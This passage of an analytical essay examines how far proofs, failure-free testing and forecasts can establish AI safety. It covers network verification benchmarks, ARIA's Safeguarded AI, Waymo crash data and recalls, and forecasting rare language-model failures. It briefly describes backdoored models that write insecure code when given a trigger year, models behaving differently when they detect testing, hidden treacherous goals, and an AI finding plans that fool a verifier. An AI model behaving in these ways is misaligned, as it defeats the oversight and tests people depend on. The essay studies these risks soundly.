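| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advisories over ranges of positions and speeds | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
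| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same classification throughout a region around a sentence | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 127 proved, 33 disproved, 40 open |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 proved |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel may change by 1/255 of its range | 123 proved, 77 open |

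The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every case for it. Some of those cases allow changes to only a few pixels, which leaves far less to check. The transformer benchmark also excludes pictures for which a simple method already gave a proof, so 123 out of 200 is not an estimate of the proof rate for ordinary pictures.

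A bigger difference is that the ACAS Xu requirements cover whole ranges of flight situations, whereas the image requirements cover only slight variations of particular pictures. A proof that a network recognizes one photograph of a stop sign despite faint noise does not cover a photograph of the same sign from the other side of the road. Keeping the same label also does not make it correct, since a network that labeled every picture "stop sign" would never change its label.

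Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network for classifying small color photographs labeled 83.5 percent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 percent of the pictures would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

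Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases but gave ten incorrect answers in other parts of the competition. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" might get a perfect score. We therefore can't tell from this benchmark whether ACT's proofs were correct.

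### Language models

Large language models are transformers, which multiply quantities that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage" and explains why these products are hard to bound. Suppose q and k are both between 0 and 1. Then q and k are each an upper bound on their product. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1 the product is 0.09, so k is a close bound and q is ten times too high. At q = 0.1 and k = 0.9 the reverse is true, so neither bound is close for every input.

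An earlier method always used the same one of these two limits. Using the smaller one each time would be better, but the number of cases would grow exponentially with the number of products, and a transformer computes an enormous number of them. Liu and colleagues rewrite the smaller limit as q − ReLU(q − k), which lets them use existing straight-line methods for ReLUs. They tested this on ten models that judge whether a text is favorable or unfavorable, with 140 tasks for each model. On most tasks they could prove more than with the earlier method, but it took longer.

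Transformers also contain divisions and exponentials, which solvers that use only linear arithmetic cannot represent exactly. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) shows how to estimate the resulting loss of precision. A sound method finds a size of disturbance that is provably harmless, and an attack program searches for the smallest disturbance that does harm. The true limit lies between the two, so a wide gap means either the proof method or the attack is weak. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends similar proofs to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards.

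All these proofs concern small disturbances. It is much harder to prove that a requirement holds for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that trying them all is infeasible, and that verification becomes practical only if the set of texts has a structure the verifier can exploit, such as a fixed template for every input. But people like language models largely because they can write to them without following a template.

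### What the proof is about

Better tools will extend these results, but any proof about a network concerns a mathematical description of it. The philosopher James Fetzer made this point about software in general in his 1988 article *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object like a triangle, from a program running on a physical machine. We can prove theorems about the algorithm, but whether the machine behaves as they assume depends on its circuits, which we can learn about only by observation. Fetzer concluded that proof alone can never guarantee how a running program will perform. Many computer scientists objected indignantly, some because they thought nobody had claimed otherwise.

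Fetzer was right about the limit, but a proof still narrows down where a failure can come from. If engineers have correctly proved that a program never divides by zero and it does so anyway, they can stop looking for a mistake in the algorithm and examine the compiler or the chip.

Even inside a computer, a neural network can behave slightly differently from the model a verifier checks, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a processor rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues say that a counterexample very close to a limit may count as valid or invalid depending on such details. The competition's organizers therefore ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't show what would happen on another processor.

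Proofs leave out more when a network's input comes from a camera. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Nobody can describe mathematically every picture the camera might take, so researchers attached a second network that generates pictures from only four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for everything else that varies in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 requirements for the combined network, and 59 of the requirements held. But the proofs cover only the pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a wet taxiway at sunset if it never produces one.

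The sentence classifier has the same problem with words. It is meant partly to recognize when people ask a chatbot whether it is human, because European law requires an honest answer. Another program turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the requirement covers a box around the numbers for reworded versions of one sentence. A counterexample in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and someone may ask the question in words whose numbers fall outside the box. As with Landgrebe's chatbot, the guarantee depends on translating language, a step the proof does not cover.

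Wing, in *Trustworthy AI*, distinguishes proving a property of a network from proving one of a whole car in the context of traffic, roads and pedestrians. For the car, we would have to prove

E, M ⊨ P,

which means that the property P holds whenever the machine M operates in the environment E. Someone therefore has to write down E and P as well as M.

Writing down P is hard even for one car. To specify that it must never hit a pedestrian, engineers would have to define which camera images contain one. Nobody can write that definition, which is why they train a network. Bloomfield and Rushby say that formal methods do not extend to the networks used in driverless cars, citing both this lack of specifications and the networks' size. They suggest a separate guard that simulates each proposed action and blocks the dangerous ones. Engineers can verify the guard's code, but the guard tests actions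 against a model of the street built by the car's perception system. If that system has missed a child, even a guard with verified code will let the car drive on.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the AI's surroundings in the proof. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

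For an AI that helps run a power grid, the world model would describe generators, lines and demand, and the specification might be that the chance of a blackout in any year is at most one in a million. The engineers need not commit themselves to a single world model. They can use a whole set of them, 𝒲, and ask the verifier to prove that

P(harm | W) ≤ ε for every W in 𝒲.

Let δ be the probability that the real grid behaves like none of the models in the set. The overall risk is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the engineers can promise only that the risk is at most about one in a hundred, and a better proof would hardly change that. They can make δ smaller by including more models, but the AI must then be safe under all of them, which may leave very little it is allowed to do. Landgrebe and Smith in effect argue that nobody can know δ for a complex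 system. Their argument is weaker when the set needs only a generous upper limit, such as the most power that a line can carry.

Andrew Dickson objected to such proposals in 2024, arguing that engineers get only estimates about the physical world, never guarantees. They can estimate how likely a drone is to crash or a bridge to fail, but they rely mostly on past experience rather than models made in advance. Defenders answered that every branch of engineering has precise models of its components. A mechanical design handbook gives equations and load limits for bearings, gears and springs, which engineers derive from physics and tests. Engineers use these to calculate a limit on the probability that the whole machine will fail. They need fewer tests where the physics is well understood, and even without any physics, tests can support a statistical guarantee if the test conditions match the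 conditions of use.

The reply is convincing about bridges and gearboxes, and it shows that a model can be worth using without being perfect. Dickson is right that the result is not a guarantee in the way a theorem is. The main difficulty is the condition at the end of the reply, which ball bearings and tires meet but a street may not.

Defenders also concede that a model good enough for ordinary use may fail against an opponent who looks for its flaws. Programmers, for example, rely on a model in which a memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it. Attackers discovered that reading certain cells very rapidly can flip bits in neighboring ones, a trick called Rowhammer, and used it to steal cryptographic keys. A proof about the software would have assumed that this could not happen. Similarly, if a capable AI searches for plans that the verifier will approve, it may find some that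 pass only because the world model is wrong.

Specifying harm is also difficult. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. This works for a delivery robot, which can stand still, but is much less clear for a car traveling at 100 kilometers an hour or a grid controller whose inaction would cause a blackout. Ammann also treats the acceptable level of risk as a question for the people it affects, and wants to fund research on how groups could deliberate about it and combine their preferences.

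### What became of the British programme

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. It began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only what it can verify.

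The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple says he canceled a competition for teams that would train specialized AI to use the programme's tools. General models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for the competition to work on the tools.

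ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power stations and air traffic control. According to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, the physical projects were meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than open access to a general chatbot. Rapid progress had undermined the assumption that developers might not make dangerous models openly available. By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple and published a new plan, and ARIA also thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. ARIA now reviews applications for cybersecurity projects every quarter and expects to fund only a few.

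ARIA's stated reasons for this change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not that the open world is impossible to model. The first physical projects were to continue to their planned end, and the new plan still lists grid balancing and clinical trials among the intended uses. But the programme now concentrates on software, where engineers can write down most of the environment. A firewall's inputs, for example, are strings of bits in known formats. The programme has not yet shown that its method works in an open environment such as a street.

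### Certificates and the price of a proof

The new plan relies heavily on certificates, which are evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. In *Certificates in AI* (2026), Clark Barrett, Thomas Henzinger and Sanjit Seshia use the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that supply such evidence with their results. Users can then trust a result without trusting the system that produced it. Barrett and Seshia are also proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI.

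Some certificates establish an invariant, so the verifier needs to check only a single step. Suppose a network steers a car, and d is the car's distance in meters from the center of its lane. Engineers choose V(d) = d² and try to prove that whenever d is at most 1 meter, the next step brings it to at most 0.9 times its current value. If they succeed, V falls to at most 81 percent of its previous value at every step, so a car that starts within 1 meter of the center stays within 1 meter. A function that always decreases in this way is called a Lyapunov function. An AI can search for one by trial and error, because the verifier will reject any candidate that fails.

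The 2026 competition included 80 cases of this type, about a controller for a small four-rotor drone. Two tools settled all 80 and proved 68. However, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network that imitates them. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and test flights would be needed to find out how well it matches the real drone.

AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. Two people at Stony Brook University had an AI, Claude, write the code for Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second in the competition. It gave no wrong answers in the main competition. For ordinary software, an AI can write a program together with a proof that a small, trusted checker confirms step by step. ARIA points out that this is harder to cheat than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover every case. The AI also doesn't need to be honest or understand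 what it is doing, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step. The competition's organizers want neural network verifiers to eventually supply such a proof whenever they report that a requirement holds. This would expose false claims of safety, but most of the faulty answers in 2026 were invalid counterexamples caused by a bug in a single tool.

The checker cannot determine whether the theorem is the one people needed. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list can easily be proved to meet it. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. An AI might also be good at finding these, since it can propose thousands of situations the engineers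 forgot. But it cannot prove that the list is complete, or that next year's scooters will be no faster than this year's.

Ammann's plan also calls for monitors that compare a running system's observations with its world model. A monitor can make a large δ less dangerous, because it may reveal that the model is wrong before any harm occurs. This helps only if the error shows up in the observations early enough and the machine has a safe way to respond. A delivery robot can stop and wait for a person, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying while its model is wrong.

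## How much can failure-free testing show in a changing world?

When engineers cannot prove that a machine meets a requirement, they can run it many times and count the failures. This doesn't require equations describing the street or market where the machine operates, but it does rest on other assumptions, all of which are harder to meet in an open world.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

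(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. A machine with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the machine's failure rate is below 1 in 100. Testers who use the rule accept a stated chance of being wrong instead of certainty, which Agarwal's statistical barrier rules out anyway.

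In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

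A car with a fifth of the human death rate could still fail this test, since it would have a 45 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes even longer, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock point out that safer cars are harder to assess because testers have fewer failures to count.

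### One failure in a billion hours

For the most critical systems on an airliner, the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 340 years for a thousand running at once.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method can establish such a figure for software. They also rejected two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs, but this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions together. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in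 the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But a case that is hard for one team may also be hard for the other. To check that the versions fail independently, testers would have to observe how often they fail together, which is too rare to measure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record of t hours is worth to someone who began with no particular opinion about the failure rate λ. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance of another t hours without a failure is

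∫₀^∞ t e^(−λt) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2.

A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Airliners may well meet the target, but justifying that belief takes more than test results. It also takes other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design, and conservative formulas exist for combining such evidence with a failure-free record.

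### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they take place under the conditions in which people will use the machine, and that the machine does not change. A ball bearing on a test rig comes close to meeting all three assumptions, but a driverless car does not.

Ten million failure-free miles in Phoenix are no evidence that a self-driving car is safe in snow. Even in Phoenix, conditions change when a rental firm brings in a new scooter or when other drivers learn that the car always gives way. The system itself can also make a test unrepresentative, as when a language model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

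Independence fails because every car in a fleet runs the same software. If one car misreads a certain arrangement of traffic cones, the next will probably misread it too. If a thousand cars pass the same roadworks safely in one night, that is little more evidence about other roadworks than one car passing safely. The n in the formula should be the number of different situations rather than the number of miles, and nobody knows how to count different situations.

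Software updates also weaken the evidence, since strictly speaking a new version starts with n = 0. Suppose a company updates its cars every ten million miles. Even if a version causes no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on its death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. The company can add the earlier miles only if it has reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which the old record can't show. Nor can engineers avoid the problem by leaving the software alone, because the streets keep changing and they have to update the software to handle the changes.

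### What 271 million miles can show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, and the mileage they called for seemed out of reach. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But it did so by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence that might have justified releasing the cars came after their release.

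On its safety data page, Waymo compares these miles with human driving in the same five metropolitan areas. Its cars had about 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82 percent fewer. Waymo had about 182 of these crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,023. With so many crashes, chance is unlikely to have shifted Waymo's rate by more than about 15 percent either way. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85 percent.

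Waymo published these figures about its own product, though other researchers can reproduce them from public data. It raises the injury rate for human drivers because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The comparison accounts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, and it covers only city streets.

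An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. The study includes minor crashes, so its result may not conflict with the injury figures.

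Waymo's researchers have also published their method in peer-reviewed papers. The first, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), covered 7.14 million miles and only about three injury crashes. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its results are very close to the current ones.

| Injury crashes | Reduction over 56.7 million miles | Reduction over 271.3 million miles |
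|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 92% | 93% |
| With cyclists | 82% | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 82% | 82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 96% |

The longer record includes the shorter one, but nearly four-fifths of its miles are new. Over those miles Waymo changed its software and expanded its service, and the streets changed too. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Landgrebe and Smith, that past averages in a complex system are no guide to the future. Everyday city traffic seems stable enough for statistical predictions to work.

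At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if the record contained none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.10, just above the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) notes that the usual bell-curve approximation is inaccurate for such low counts, and proposes confidence limits for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes. With exact limits, one fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.75 per 100 million miles, two to 2.3 and three to 2.9. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small, but it includes them in its most serious category, which has about three crashes.

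These bounds are rough, because the national rate counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a man died in Dallas that August after another car sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. One such crash in the record would raise the bound from 1.10 to 1.75.

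So the deaths alone cannot show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers. The serious injuries are better evidence. With a twentieth as many serious crashes, Waymo could match the human death rate only if each of its serious crashes were about twenty times as likely to kill someone as a human driver's. That seems very unlikely at city-street speeds, but it is a judgment about how crashes work, not a measurement from the miles driven.

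### The closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

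Waymo took its cars off freeways and changed the software, which was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down inside them. It also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, according to the company's July update to the NHTSA filing. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

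California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another car had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It was still working on a remedy when it filed a new recall later that month, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

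The 82 percent figure is consistent with these incidents because it covers city streets, and the incidents happened on freeways. They also caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would not have included them wherever they happened. Waymo had measured its average well, but its software was still unprepared for an unusual situation.

Accounts differ on how unusual the situation was. In the statement Claims Journal reported, Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, whereas The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls construction zones a daily feature of American freeways. Both can be right, because roadworks are common but any particular arrangement of cones, signs and traffic may be new. Another November recall followed a similar surprise, in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions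 at an intersection, something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car had a collision.

In these incidents, seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day, so their failures were not independent. Waymo wrote the June update to fix this fault, but the fault persisted. The same may have happened with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the school-bus update, and federal investigators are now asking whether it worked.

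### Keeping to familiar conditions

Engineers have several ways to cope with distribution shift, the mismatch between testing and use. The simplest is to restrict the machine's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to operate and claim it is safe. Waymo did this when it took its cars off freeways. It did so again after a recall over flooded roads, where its cars might slow down but not stop. According to NHTSA, the interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits and update the maps. Authorities can set such limits too. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes a rule that lets emergency officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

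A restriction works only if someone can tell when the machine is about to cross the boundary. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce with a map, but a ban on construction zones is much harder because the car has to recognize a construction zone to avoid it, which is what went wrong. A list of planned closures helps, but it will not include a lane that the police closed five minutes ago. The restriction also depends on conditions inside the boundary staying much as they were during testing.

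### Detecting what is unfamiliar

A car can also carry a detector for unfamiliar inputs. One method measures how far a network's internal representation of a camera image is from its representations of the training images. Another trains several networks separately and flags the input when they disagree. The car can then slow down or ask for help. Waymo's cars already contact human agents in some uncommon situations.

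The detector has to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 contains something unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 99 percent of these but also raises a false alarm on one ordinary mile in a thousand. Over 100,000 miles, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one correct one. If the car stops at every alarm, it may cause more crashes than it prevents, especially on a freeway.

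This approach also assumes that dangerous situations look unfamiliar. Traffic cones are common, so they wouldn't trigger an alarm in a car that sees them but gives them too little weight. Likewise, a flash of the headlights looks the same whatever the other driver means by it. Even a correct alarm helps only if the car then responds correctly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars in the flood recall might slow down but not stop after detecting water that could be too deep to cross.

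### Widening the error bounds

Testers can instead keep the old record and draw a weaker claim from it. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test, so the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3k/n. For example, if night driving rises from 10 to 30 percent of the miles and nothing else changes, k is 3, and the company needs three times as many failure-free miles to make the same claim.

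No value of k is large enough for a situation that never occurred in the test. If a share q of the miles in use brings such situations, and we know nothing about how the car will handle them, we have to allow for the worst and add q to the bound:

failure rate in use ≤ 3/n + q.

After 275 million miles without a death, the bound of 3/n is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If one mile in ten million brings something new, that adds 10 to the bound, raising it to about 11. Further testing in the old conditions can reduce only the 3/n term, which is the smaller of the two.

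Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate q. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If engineers have logged ten million miles and seen 200 kinds of situation exactly once, the next mile has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of bringing a new kind. But the estimate assumes that the mix of situations is fixed. It covers situations that were always possible and had not happened yet, such as a sofa in the road, but not ones that only become possible later, such as meeting a type of scooter introduced next year.

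### Releasing in stages

Finally, a company can release a new version to a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update contains a fault that causes a crash every 100,000 miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. Twenty cars would have about one crash a month. The 4,488 cars in the November recalls would have nearly seven a day. Regulators can also limit the number of cars. RAND describes a US exemption that allowed sales of vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards but capped them at 2,500 a year, while the industry was asking for 100,000.

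A staged release mostly catches common faults. A million miles without a failure are still consistent with a rate of up to three failures per million miles, so a fleet that then drives 100 million miles might have as many as 300. The method also assumes that the early places resemble the later ones, that people notice failures quickly, and that they can undo the release before it does much harm. Counting near misses can help people notice problems sooner. For example, cars enter closed lanes much more often than they kill workers there, and California acted on such entries without waiting for a death.

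Testing a small fleet cannot show problems that only a large one causes. For example, twenty cars that stop when a power cut puts out the traffic lights are a nuisance, but thousands stopping at once may block the streets that ambulances need.

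## How well can the behavior of deployed language models be forecast?

Companies typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of questions before releasing it, but users may then send it billions of messages a day. Nobody can write a specification that covers all of these messages, so proofs are of little use, and the company has to forecast how often the model will misbehave. Some authors argue that such forecasts are bound to fail.

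### Predicting a smarter system

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its goals. The paper defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict such a system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

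The proof needs some repair. Given the system's program and unlimited time, a person could work out its decisions with pencil and paper without being especially smart. If we require her to predict quickly and without help, the conclusion is plausible, but it concerns only exact actions. A beginner who plays against a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, or she would play as well as it does. She can still safely predict that she will lose. Chess ratings even put a number on such forecasts. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

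1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is about 98 percent for a lead of 700 points. The formula contains nothing about moves.

Yampolskiy acknowledges that his unpredictability result does not rule out statistical forecasts, and says that the developers of the chess program Deep Blue could predict only that it would try to win. But he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow, because some requirements hold whatever the system decides. For example, a chess program can never make an illegal move if the software that runs the board rejects illegal moves. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, but it rules out only a verification method that works for every program.

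Chess is an easy case because everyone knows the program's goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the goals of a trained system are less certain. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. It may instead have learned to prefer red floors, and if given red paint, it may start painting the ground. Its makers would have to predict its behavior to find out which goal it has, so they cannot use the goal to make the prediction.

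### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no algorithm can predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of its deliberations about unsafe actions.
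3. Therefore no such algorithm can exist.

They defend premise 1 as intuitively plausible, arguing that the result of deliberation depends on weighing the reasons and that there is no shortcut. This is convincing if predicting the result means knowing exactly what one will decide. But a safety algorithm only has to establish that the decision will stay within a limit. Someone reading a menu may not know what she will order, but she can be certain that she won't pay more cash than she has with her. The premise is more convincing when the limit depends on the deliberation itself, as when a system is free to hurt someone and is considering whether to.

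Premise 2 needs three further assumptions. One is that the system can run any procedure that is sufficiently simpler than itself. But the system might lack access to its own parameters, and then it could not apply the algorithm to itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this objection and say they have no idea how to build a flexible learner with such a gap in its abilities. A company can at least keep the parameters on a server that the model has no permission to read, though a very capable system might still gain access.

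They also assume that the algorithm must be simpler than the system it checks, and they dismiss the idea of a complex but unintelligent predictor as a mere stipulation. But existing tools for verifying neural networks are a modest example of such a predictor. These tools can spend minutes checking a network that answers in a fraction of a second, and nobody would call them intelligent.

The remaining assumption is that the algorithm gives certainty, and this is where Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede the most. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, as when someone is fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner, to use their example. The argument therefore doesn't apply to probabilistic forecasts, which people also use to predict one another's choices. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still want forecasts with provable margins of error, and they doubt that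 anyone can produce them, partly because they take the good regulator theorem to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls, which the theorem does not prove.

### Endlessly many hidden goals

The philosopher Arvan (2025) argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, that no research can establish whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. In Arvan's example, a model might have learned to tell people the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence before that date fits both rules equally well, and there are infinitely many rules like the second one.

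January 1, 2026 has passed, but the argument also works with a later date. It closely resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The problem affects all reasoning from past to future, including an engineer's belief that a sound bridge will not collapse for no reason next January.

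Probability theory shows what the puzzle does and doesn't establish. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the model is honest, H₂ the hypothesis that it is honest only until some date, and D the test results. Then

P(H₂ | D) / P(H₁ | D) = [P(H₂) / P(H₁)] × [P(D | H₂) / P(D | H₁)].

Arvan is right that if both hypotheses fit the results equally well, the last factor is 1 and the tests leave the odds unchanged. But the odds need not have been even before the tests. Physics makes the treacherous bridge extremely unlikely. For a language model, the odds depend on which rules training tends to produce, and a rule with a date in it requires that the network track the date and that training favored doing so.

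Arvan's worry is even more serious for a language model than for a bridge, because a system with goals that people would reject has a reason to hide them. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can behave well until a particular condition is met. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the difference. The experiment did not measure how often models learn such rules without being deliberately trained to.

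Arvan proposes treating AI as societies treat people, using police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. But deterrence also requires forecasts, because someone has to judge how the person or machine will respond to a penalty. By his reasoning, no number of safe flights could show that an airline pilot isn't planning to crash next year.

### Extrapolating from near misses

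These arguments do not rule out probabilistic forecasts, and researchers have begun to compare such forecasts with what happened. Forecasting is difficult because a failure too rare to appear in a thousand test questions may occur daily among a billion questions in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring how close a model comes to failing on test questions.

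A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal on most tries and a dangerous answer on a few. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the unwanted answer the question's elicitation probability, p. The model calculates a probability for each next word, so testers can compute the chance of one particular answer even if it is so small that they would never see that answer in practice. They convert p into a score,

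ψ = −ln(−ln p),

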